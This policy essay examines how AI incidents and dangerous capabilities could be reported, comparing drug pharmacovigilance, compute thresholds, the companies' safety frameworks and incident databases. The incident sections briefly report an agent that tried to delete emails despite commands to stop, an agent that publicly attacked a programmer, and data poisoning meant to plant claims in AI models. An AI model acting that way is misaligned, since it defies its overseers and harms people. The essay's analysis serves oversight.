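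FDA medical device reports are not very informative about AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them, about a quarter. Another 148, about a third, had too little information to tell. The reporting form was designed for pumps and implants, and it has no fields for what the software recommended or whether the doctor followed it.

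Drug regulators also rely on a shared vocabulary, coding every report with terms from the medical dictionary MedDRA. The European Medicines Agency calls such a classification a precondition for automated screening. AI has nothing as widely used. Suppose 12 people complain that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about painkillers, and staff log four complaints under "hallucination", four under "misinformation" and four under "unsafe medical advice". If a signal requires at least five reports in one category, these complaints produce none. Under a practical test in the agency's guideline, terms can be merged if an ordinary reporter looking at a single case could not tell which one to use.

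Misuse should be treated separately. The guideline warns against comparing medicines by how often reports mention abuse or overdose, because those words mean different things for different products. Comparing a chatbot's reporting ratios for "jailbreak" or "fraud" with an image generator's would mislead for the same reason.

A drug is the same substance from one year to the next, and the EU's product dictionary has 1,434,187 entries to identify what a patient took. An AI company can change a model overnight and keep its name. Dozens of apps can also use the same model, so 12 complaints about one fault may look like one complaint about each of 12 products. An AI report therefore needs the underlying model's name and version, which the company running the app may not know. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a factory produces a bad batch, and the guideline suggests watching for sudden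 jumps in reports about a product. The same check would suit model updates, although the agency cautions that there has been little research on how well it works.

AI authorities also lack usage counts. The proportional reporting ratio does not need them because it uses reports about other products instead. Dai and colleagues' test does need data on who uses the system, and their vaccine example worked only because the US government had tracked who was vaccinated. For most AI products, only the company has that data. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes the same point about nearly everything that happens after release. A reporting rule could require a company to send user numbers with its incident reports, and to break those numbers down by age or region where it can.

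A harder problem is choosing what to compare an AI product with. The ratio assumes that most other products in the database have nothing to do with the event, which is usually true of medicines because they differ so much. If a regulator compares one chatbot with all AI products, including hiring tools and image generators, any chatbot will look unusually prone to giving bad medical advice. If it compares the chatbot only with other chatbots, it will miss every fault they all share, because the ratio will be 1. Chatbots from different companies have similar training and may well fail in similar ways. Disproportionality is therefore a good way to find the worst chatbot, but a poor way to find out whether chatbots in general are harmful.

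From 2018 the EU ran a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about certain medicines and notified regulators. By December 2025 they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one. The companies had little to add because regulators were already searching the same data, and the EU has now dropped the requirement to send notifications. An AI company would be in a weaker position because it sees only the complaints about its own products and cannot calculate a ratio, so the authority has to hold the pooled complaints and search them.

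Current AI laws would leave that pool of reports almost empty. California's threshold is too high to produce many reports, and the EU's draft "large scale" test for fundamental rights relies on each company to judge the scale of a harm that often shows only when reports are pooled. If ten companies use the same hiring software and each wrongly rejects 30 people, each may see 30 unrelated mistakes, and none has to report them to the authority, which could add them up. Dai and colleagues point to a partial remedy in Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets individuals complain directly to the authorities. Few rejected applicants will know that software turned them down, so the authority would do better to require companies to send a yearly count of complaints, by product and type, with no minimum.

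## Triggers for reporting dangerous capabilities

Pooled complaints can reveal a danger only after a product has started to hurt people. A capability report has to come earlier, so its trigger must be something a developer can measure now as a proxy for possible future harm. Laws mostly use the size of the training run, while companies mostly test what the finished model can do.

### Training compute as a single bar

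The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's duties but not California's.

A compute threshold is the simplest kind of uniform threshold, and it is easy to apply because the developer can work out the figure before training starts. This lets the AI Act require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists, and so before any test could give a warning.

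The threshold is fixed, but training runs keep growing. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice have warned that the 10^25 threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, although they wrote the Code's safety duties with 5 to 15 providers in mind. If the AI Office received a full safety report on each of 300 models, it would have difficulty finding the few that mattered.

The Commission can raise the threshold, but a higher threshold would miss more models that matter, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threefold improvement in both compute and efficiency to illustrate normal progress. If efficiency improved that much every year, a model trained with 10^25 operations would nearly match one that had needed 10^26 two years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more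 models that are ordinary for their time, while the models just below it become more capable every year.

Compute also leaves out most of what makes a particular model dangerous. A small model trained on virus genomes could be more useful to a weapon maker than a far larger one trained on web pages. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, and they can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Two copies of a model have the same compute figure even if someone has removed the safeguards from one of them.

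California's SB 53 adds revenue as a second proxy, reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is an even weaker guide to danger than compute. Both are reasonable ways to decide who must test their models and report to the authority, but neither can show which reports are urgent.

### What the companies measure

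The leading developers have set separate thresholds in each domain for what a model can do. Unlike compute thresholds, these are weighted by potential harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework is designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on the company's policy page on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying the framework's two levels, High and Critical, in August 2026.

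| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help for novices | Tracked level: help that risks significant harm. Critical level: help that adds harm at severe scale |
| New weapons | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | No separate level |
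| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: breaks into many well-defended critical systems unaided | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research | Progress well above historical rates, then automation of any research team at comparable cost |

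The entries in each row look similar but do not refer to the same level of harm. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. Google gives no number for "severe". A model that could help someone kill 500 people would reach ten times the casualty figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk but still fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

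The companies also use different starting points to measure how much a model helps. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A later starting point makes the same model look less helpful.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set different thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no multiple specified. A threefold speed-up would meet Anthropic's threshold, fall short of that OpenAI test, and probably meet Google's.

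Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests its models' hacking skills and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany each release. If OpenAI reported crossing a cyber threshold and Anthropic did not, an official could not conclude that Anthropic's models were worse at hacking.

Each company roughly weights its thresholds by the stakes, but the thresholds are not comparable between companies. Google comes closest to stating its reasoning. It recommends a higher level of security for models that speed up AI research than for models that help with cyberattacks, partly because society can adapt to stolen hacking tools and automated defences can help. None of the three companies publishes the estimates needed to apply the cost rule, so outsiders cannot check whether the weighting is right.

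### What happens when a model crosses

Under all three frameworks, crossing a threshold mainly obliges the company to add protections. Telling the government is a side matter.

At Anthropic, a model that can help with known weapons must have filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and stronger security. If a model can help with new weapons, the company extends those protections to more kinds of use. It also drafts recommendations for detecting attacks with such weapons early and shares them with policymakers. The AI research threshold calls for ambitious security projects and logging of all critical AI development inside the company.

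Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. That is twice the longest deadline the Code of Practice sets for a first report on an incident.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment, which is a sensible way to allow for surprises. Its promise to governments is much narrower, as it "aims" to share information when a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, it need not give notice under the framework.

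When Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, it may also consider what rivals have released. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding little danger. That argument is reasonable for release decisions but a poor basis for reporting, because the second and third companies to cross a threshold would have less reason to report it just as the capability was spreading.

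OpenAI requires security controls for models that reach High capability and, before release, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. It had to work one out in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It told the public the day after reaching this conclusion, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

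The "cannot rule out" wording in that announcement triggers the response while the evidence is still uncertain, whereas Google's "has reached" requires a finding first. Where the possible harm is very large, the cost rule favours OpenAI's wording.

### The reports that the law adds

An authority that relied on these frameworks would learn about dangerous capabilities when a company chose to report them. The EU and California have each added a reporting trigger that does not depend on a threshold being crossed.

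Under the Code of Practice, signatories must define risk tiers for systemic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They send the AI Office a report on each model around the time it goes on the market, whichever tier it is in. Companies choose where each tier begins, but the AI Office also sees results for models just below a tier's threshold.

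California's SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use on a schedule, so a developer cannot avoid them by deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. The summaries matter most for models that are never released outside the company. Google's framework, for example, requires a full capability assessment before a new model's first outside release, and it requires safeguards against misuse only for outside releases. However, SB 53 does not specify how detailed the summaries must be, and a short paragraph saying that risks remain low could satisfy an inattentive reader.

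The law also requires large developers to publish their thresholds. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Known weapons, new weapons

Anthropic has published several judgements in a row on the same question in biology, which show how a company applies such thresholds. It calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. The distinction reflects a difference in potential harm, since society has some defences against known agents and may have none against a new one.

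Anthropic has treated every recent top model as CB-1 and none as CB-2, but with varying confidence:

- June 2026, Mythos 5: below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to the system card, *Claude Fable 5*.
- 1 September, Mythos 5.1: below CB-2, a judgement that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) holds "with some uncertainty".
- 22 September, Opus 5.5: below CB-2, because it was only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and had not fixed several weaknesses that had ruled that model out, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model.
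- 9 November, Mythos 5.2: below CB-2 again.

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 therefore ended up at the same level, although their scores differed a good deal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on difficult scientific tasks. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of the 16 in one about rare earths believed that they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 working days.

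Mythos 5.2 stayed below the threshold because its ideas were not good enough. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Those are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not stated which number would have changed it, whether 4 out of 10, 6 out of 10, or 30 working days. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle the matter. One argument for leaving this open is that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, which was Anthropic's reasoning when it stopped using them in 2024. But without a published number, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic judged carefully or chose the answer that suited it.

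Mowshowitz also worries that the scores rise a little with each model, and that one day someone will find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", Mowshowitz writes. Such a jump could happen without a new model, even after testing has ended, if a team supplied its own judgement and used the model only for analysis, or if software made the model check its ideas.

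The usual protection against a sudden jump in capability is a buffer, which means acting well before a model reaches the threshold. Google's alert thresholds are an example. Anthropic's first policy also had a buffer, requiring tests to give warning at one-sixth of the compute at which a model would reach the threshold. The company dropped the number in 2024 because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. The admission was honest, but the company still needed a margin of safety.

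### The trial with 153 novices

Counting how much work a model saves does not show whether it helps someone do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks, done in a real laboratory, together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

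Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models made no significant difference on that measure.

Other results from the trial, however, favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

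The trial was large and expensive by the standards of this field, but it still could not distinguish harm from a considerable benefit, mostly because so few people finished. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate, from 6% to 12%. The models would be out of date by the time 700 novices had been recruited and trained, and Mythos 5.2 is more than a year newer than any model in this trial.

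Anthropic turned on its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, a month before the trial began, because it could not rule out that its newest model had passed the threshold for known weapons. The trial does not prove this was a false alarm, because its results could not rule out a 2.6-fold improvement. Acting without certainty was the right choice if the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm they might prevent. The trial is better evidence against relying on written tests alone, since models that do well on biology questions gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab.

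A trial like this isn't possible for new weapons. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of relevant specialists, which is too few to randomise, and it would be unethical to ask a team to build a new pathogen to see if it works. Developers have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion, so the evidence is weakest for the threshold with the highest stakes.

### Marking your own exam

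When the evidence is this loose, it matters who interprets it. Each of the three companies writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they decide that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must pay for extra safeguards or accept delays.

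Anthropic has rewritten both of its hardest thresholds this year. Until May 2026, the higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. A month later, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic conceded that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet placed it below CB-2. That placement would have been much harder to justify under the old wording, although "well-resourced" and "moderately resourced" are not the same. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it made the threshold harder to cross just as a model came near it.

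Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In February, the company admitted that ruling out that it had been crossed required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it specified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. In early November METR, the research group that had examined OpenAI's July breach, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three, compared with the threshold of two.

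In the Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one day later, in an amended share prospectus, the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner rightly notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company. The policy does allow a finding based on expected progress, but nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted either answer from the published figures. Mowshowitz, who read the system card before the prospectus news had spread, objected strongly to the judgment in the card.

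None of this shows bad faith. Anthropic logs its changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on both revised thresholds. Both companies have also announced threshold crossings that create trouble for them, as OpenAI did with Astra. Those announcements are weaker evidence of candour than they seem, because customers and investors also learn from them that the model is capable. The worrying case is a company that is nearly sure its model is safe, is weeks from a launch, and has one awkward test result.

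Outside testing reduces the problem less than it appears to. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on ordinary API access and some information from the company, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's separate assessment of research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information, so closer access is possible when a company agrees to it.

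Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the company has concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and has also removed important details from the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. Otherwise, outside review starts only after the company has decided for itself whether the model crosses the threshold, which is the decision that most needs checking.

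SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This deters a company from lying about a threshold but doesn't stop it from openly rewriting one. The Code of Practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, including for a company that has looked for evaluators and found none.

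A regulator probably lacks the expertise to write its own biology thresholds, but it could deal with much of this without them. It could require each company to file its thresholds, and the results that would count as crossing them, before testing starts. It could require a company that changes a threshold to judge its next model under both the old and new wording and report both answers. It could also require companies to send the raw results for every major model, including those they consider safe. If these rules had applied to Mythos 5 in June, the regulator would have had Anthropic's answer under both versions of the biology threshold and would have known whether the May revision changed the outcome.

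## Testing a trigger against recorded incidents to find what it misses

Before adopting an incident trigger, a rule-maker can test it by applying it to past events and listing the ones it would have left unreported. The public record of AI incidents now contains enough events to do this, though most are there because a journalist wrote about them.

### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database's editors review submissions from the public and from experts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that they added 148 entries between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618. The numbering has since passed 1,780, according to the database's *Chatbot developers* page. The editors accept alleged harms and near-harms as well as proven ones. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the escalation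 framework mentioned earlier, reports that they also set a low bar for causation, under which AI needs only to be a necessary link in the chain.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of that gap probably comes from how they count. The monitor includes hazards, and its software is likely to treat an article that appears more than four days after the others as a new event. The AI Incident Database keeps one entry per type of failure and files notable repeats under it as variants.

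MIT's tracker uses a language model to read and grade reports from the AI Incident Database, and has graded 1,600 so far, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The model scores each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) through 4 (severe) to 5 (catastrophic) that builds on an earlier one from CSET. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in a pilot with ten incidents, the better models matched the experts' agreed grades about as well as the experts had matched each other.

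Without the tracker, few entries would have a severity grade. When editors of the AI Incident Database reviewed their records in 2024, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET harm coding.

### Why the counts are not rates

Fifteen of the first 122 entries in Atherton's list concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked back through older cases. The list also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a scam dated 2020. Atherton warns readers not to use clusters like the Kosovo one to measure how often harm occurs.

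Press coverage distorts the record in other ways. The OECD's sources lean towards English-language outlets. Reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, but Gomez and colleagues say there is no evidence that the problem itself has eased. The OECD found that incidents are a shrinking share of all AI news, which could mean that AI has become safer or only that the press covers AI more. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts among them, which is a safer use of the data than estimating harm.

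Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people used a given system, and nobody outside the companies knows that. So the record can show that a kind of event happens and whether a proposed trigger would require reporting it, but not how many reports a year the trigger would produce.

The selection also makes harm-based triggers look better than they are. Newspapers cover deaths and frauds far more readily than an agent that escaped but caused no harm. A trigger that requires harm will therefore miss a smaller share of published incidents than of all incidents.

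### Fifty casualties and the EU's four harms

Readers can filter the MIT AI Risk Initiative's data for incidents graded 4 or above, but those grades don't match California's casualty figure or the EU's list of harms. A rough count is possible from the titles of the first 122 entries in Atherton's list, Incidents 1471 to 1592. Titles give only a crude idea of how badly someone was hurt, so each figure could be off by several.

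| Bar | Entries that might pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | 1 or 2 | 1–2% |
| EU list: death or serious harm to health only | 12 | 10% |
| Adding possible breaches of fundamental-rights law | 26 | 21% |
| Adding damaged property and stolen money | 40 | 33% |

The entry most likely to have more than 50 casualties is the deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The second is the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, when Google's Android alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Tens of thousands died, but nobody knows how many of them a better alert would have saved.

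Neither event would likely be reported under current law. The AI Act excludes military systems, and a missed earthquake warning is not among the acts listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk. One or two entries in this batch meet California's casualty threshold, but probably none meet its full definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's list selects far more incidents, though the number depends on how one reads it. The 12 health entries include a stroke during surgery with an AI navigation tool, a fatal crash in which the driver blamed driver assistance, and suicides after conversations with chatbots. Families and prosecutors allege most of the links to AI, and providers would dispute many of them. Eight of the 14 possible rights breaches involve sexual images made with AI, and two are wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. The Commission's draft "large scale"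 test would probably exclude both arrests. The last row depends on whether savings lost to a voice-cloning scam count as property. The EU's 5% test doesn't settle this because it was written with objects in mind.

Article 73 would cover fewer incidents than the table suggests, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 35% of recorded incidents as high-risk and another 3% as prohibited uses. Two of the harms the EU lists hardly appear in the record. None of the 122 titles describes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found one incident in the whole tracker with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

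Rule-makers should pay most attention to the entries that fail every row. In Incident 1542, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite commands to stop. In Incident 1541, a robotaxi drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and its passenger got out. Nobody was hurt in either, but an authority that wants early warning would probably rather receive these two reports than many of the 40 that pass.

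### Eight questions about each incident

Counting titles shows how many events a bar selects. To learn why a trigger misses the others, someone has to take individual cases through it step by step. Gomez and colleagues did this for a framework of their own, which decides when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew up 27 candidate criteria from AI laws and from rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields, and kept eight:

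1. Was AI a causal factor, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Has one of three grave things happened? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of the ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of them leads to escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
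4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale in any single category? If so, the incident escalates.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that one country can't contain?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, from a fault that other systems may share? If so, other countries get an alert.

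An incident that meets none of the conditions is not considered further. The assessors applied these questions to ten real cases, then varied details of each, such as the number of countries involved or the data available from the developer, to see when the answer changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
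| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of people without consent, including children | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| More than 280 linked websites planted Kremlin-aligned claims for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database open with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
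| An agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Five incidents escalated, two became alerts and three dropped out. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a traceable cause. Its near-miss question also worked for Moltbook, which scored only 2 or 3 on realised harm alone. Security researchers got into Moltbook within three minutes, and the operator closed the hole before anyone is known to have exploited it.

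As in the batch of 122 titles, the incident that most clearly seemed to exceed 50 casualties was military. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the targeting case would have scored 5 without the exclusion, and ask whether a framework should at least refer such cases to someone else.

### Waiting for harm that the developer can't see

Gomez and colleagues compare their questions with the AI Act and California's SB 53 and identify several designs that lead authorities to miss incidents. One is to wait for confirmed harm. When thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice within hours, but it cannot see into the laboratory or criminal group where the copy ends up. Whoever later treats the victims has no reason to connect them with a stolen model. Under SB 53 the theft becomes reportable only when it results in an injury, which the developer may never learn about.

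Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, the developer holds nearly all the early evidence and has the least reason to report it. They take this as an argument for mandatory reporting, and it is a good one, since even a willing company can't confirm an injury it can't observe. The duty has to be triggered by something the company can see, such as the theft itself.

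The argument doesn't cover every case. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign produced no meaningful signal in any developer's systems. The French government's disinformation unit, journalists and a media auditor pieced the campaign together from outside, and the auditor found that ten leading chatbots repeated the campaign's claims 33% of the time. Pooling every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern. In the Moltbook case, the platform's operator held the evidence, so a reporting duty that applied only to model developers would have missed it.

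Gomez and colleagues illustrate the problem of late triggers with the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account for violent activity but did not tell the police, because the conversations fell short of its own threshold for credible and imminent risk. Yet the case fails the first question in their framework, because AI was a possible means of detecting the attack and not a cause of it. The ricin plot also fails, because only the police could establish what part AI had played. Asking about causation first can therefore bring back the delay that the third question is meant to prevent. A rule-maker could accept a reasonable suspicion of causation when the possible harm is extreme.

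### Counting one image at a time

At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexual images an hour. No single user was responsible, and each image alone would score only 2 or 3. Gomez and colleagues estimate that together the images would score 4 or 5. Under a rule that grades incidents one by one, every image would fall in the monitoring category. SB 53 has the same limitation because a single incident must meet its 50-casualty threshold.

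The framework's answer is aggregation, which means counting related small incidents as one larger incident. It recognises three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time window:

- technical, such as the same model or training data, within about 30 days
- contextual, such as the same kind of companion chatbot, within about 60 days
- the same behaviour in different models, such as flattery or invented facts, within about 90 days

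The windows get longer because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. EU rules for banks combine related computer failures in a similar way.

A developer can usually check only for a technical cause, because the other two require reports from rival companies. The windows can also close too early. Investigators linked the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen a window when new evidence arrives. It also doesn't group incidents by who was behind them, the only thing the Russian cases clearly had in common.

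The third category has the opposite weakness. Atherton's batch contains 19 failures in court filings, journalism and official documents, many of them citations that AI had made up. A rule that groups incidents by behaviour would combine all those within 90 days of each other into one large incident, along with any case of a medical chatbot inventing a dosage. The total would depend mostly on how broadly someone had defined "invented facts". An authority should define the groups before it starts counting, just as drug regulators need agreed terms before they can search pooled reports.

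### Legal terms that nobody can check in time

Some triggers fail because no one can apply them under time pressure. The EU's rights clause is the usual example, but Gomez and colleagues find a similar fault in the clause on "serious harm to a person's health". Applying it requires a way to measure seriousness, and model developers don't see medical outcomes. The Commission's draft test is whether the person was admitted to hospital. Hospitals and device makers could check this, but it would help a chatbot company very little, because users rarely tell a chatbot that using it led to a hospital admission.

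As a remedy, they propose agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes. For a chatbot, that might be the number of conversations in which the model gave a suicidal user information about methods. The substitute is cruder than the law, and a company could meet it while breaking the law, or fail it while obeying the law. But a company can count it the same day. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing a draft definition on real incidents with the people who will have to use it, since many terms look clear until someone applies them to a case.

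### Harm without an event

Chatbot users with signs of mental illness are the hardest case in the study. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's grasp of reality, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 and mild potential in about one in 50 to one in 70. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

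Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning continuing low-level harm across many people with no start date, end date or single event to report. Existing rules all assume an event, and so does Gomez and colleagues' own framework. The answer to its question about spread across borders is always "yes" for any chatbot used worldwide. An authority that accepts that answer has to keep the case escalated indefinitely, which makes escalation meaningless, while one that rejects it loses sight of the harm.

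The figures are also weaker evidence of harm than they look, because in any group of several hundred million people, many will have a psychotic or suicidal episode whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI's percentage doesn't distinguish people the product made worse from people who would have been ill anyway. Anthropic's study measured only the potential for harm, as its researchers acknowledge. There are reports, mostly from the US, of hospital admissions, deaths and lawsuits, but it is usually impossible to tell whether a particular person would have been well without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing groups instead, to see whether harm is more common than normal among people with a particular pattern of interaction.

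### Reporting an abnormal rise

Fraud has long been a standing condition for banks, because some customers lose money to it every day. Regulators compare total losses with their usual level and step in when the total exceeds a set tolerance, rather than asking for an emergency report on each loss. The Bank of England applies a related idea to service failures, requiring firms to set the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose comparing AI harm with its usual level too. The reportable event would be an abnormal rise in how common or severe the harm is, or a change in who suffers it. This differs from the ratios that drug regulators calculate, which compare a product with other products and not with its own past.

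Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and a baseline of 0.07%, or 560,000 people. If each person's risk is independent, chance would move that number by roughly 750 from week to week, about a tenth of one per cent. Almost any change would be statistically significant, so the tolerance has to reflect how much extra harm is enough to matter. A 10% rise would mean 56,000 more people.

A companion app with 100,000 users and the same baseline would have 70 such people in an average week, and that number would typically vary by about eight by chance. A 10% rise is only seven people, too few to distinguish from chance in a single week. The company would need to pool about six weeks of data to detect it, or more if the same users recur from week to week. A single percentage applied to every company would work for the large chatbot but raise frequent false alarms at the small app.

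The choice of baseline can also hide a problem. If the share rises by 2% every month, an alarm set for a 10% monthly rise never sounds, although the share is 27% higher after a year. Comparing each month with a fixed reference as well would catch the increase. Harm can grow even when the share is constant. If the number of users doubles from 400 million to 800 million and the share stays at 0.07%, another 280,000 people are at risk. The total also doesn't show who is affected. If under-18s went from 5% to 10% of the 560,000, 28,000 more of them would be affected with no change in the total.

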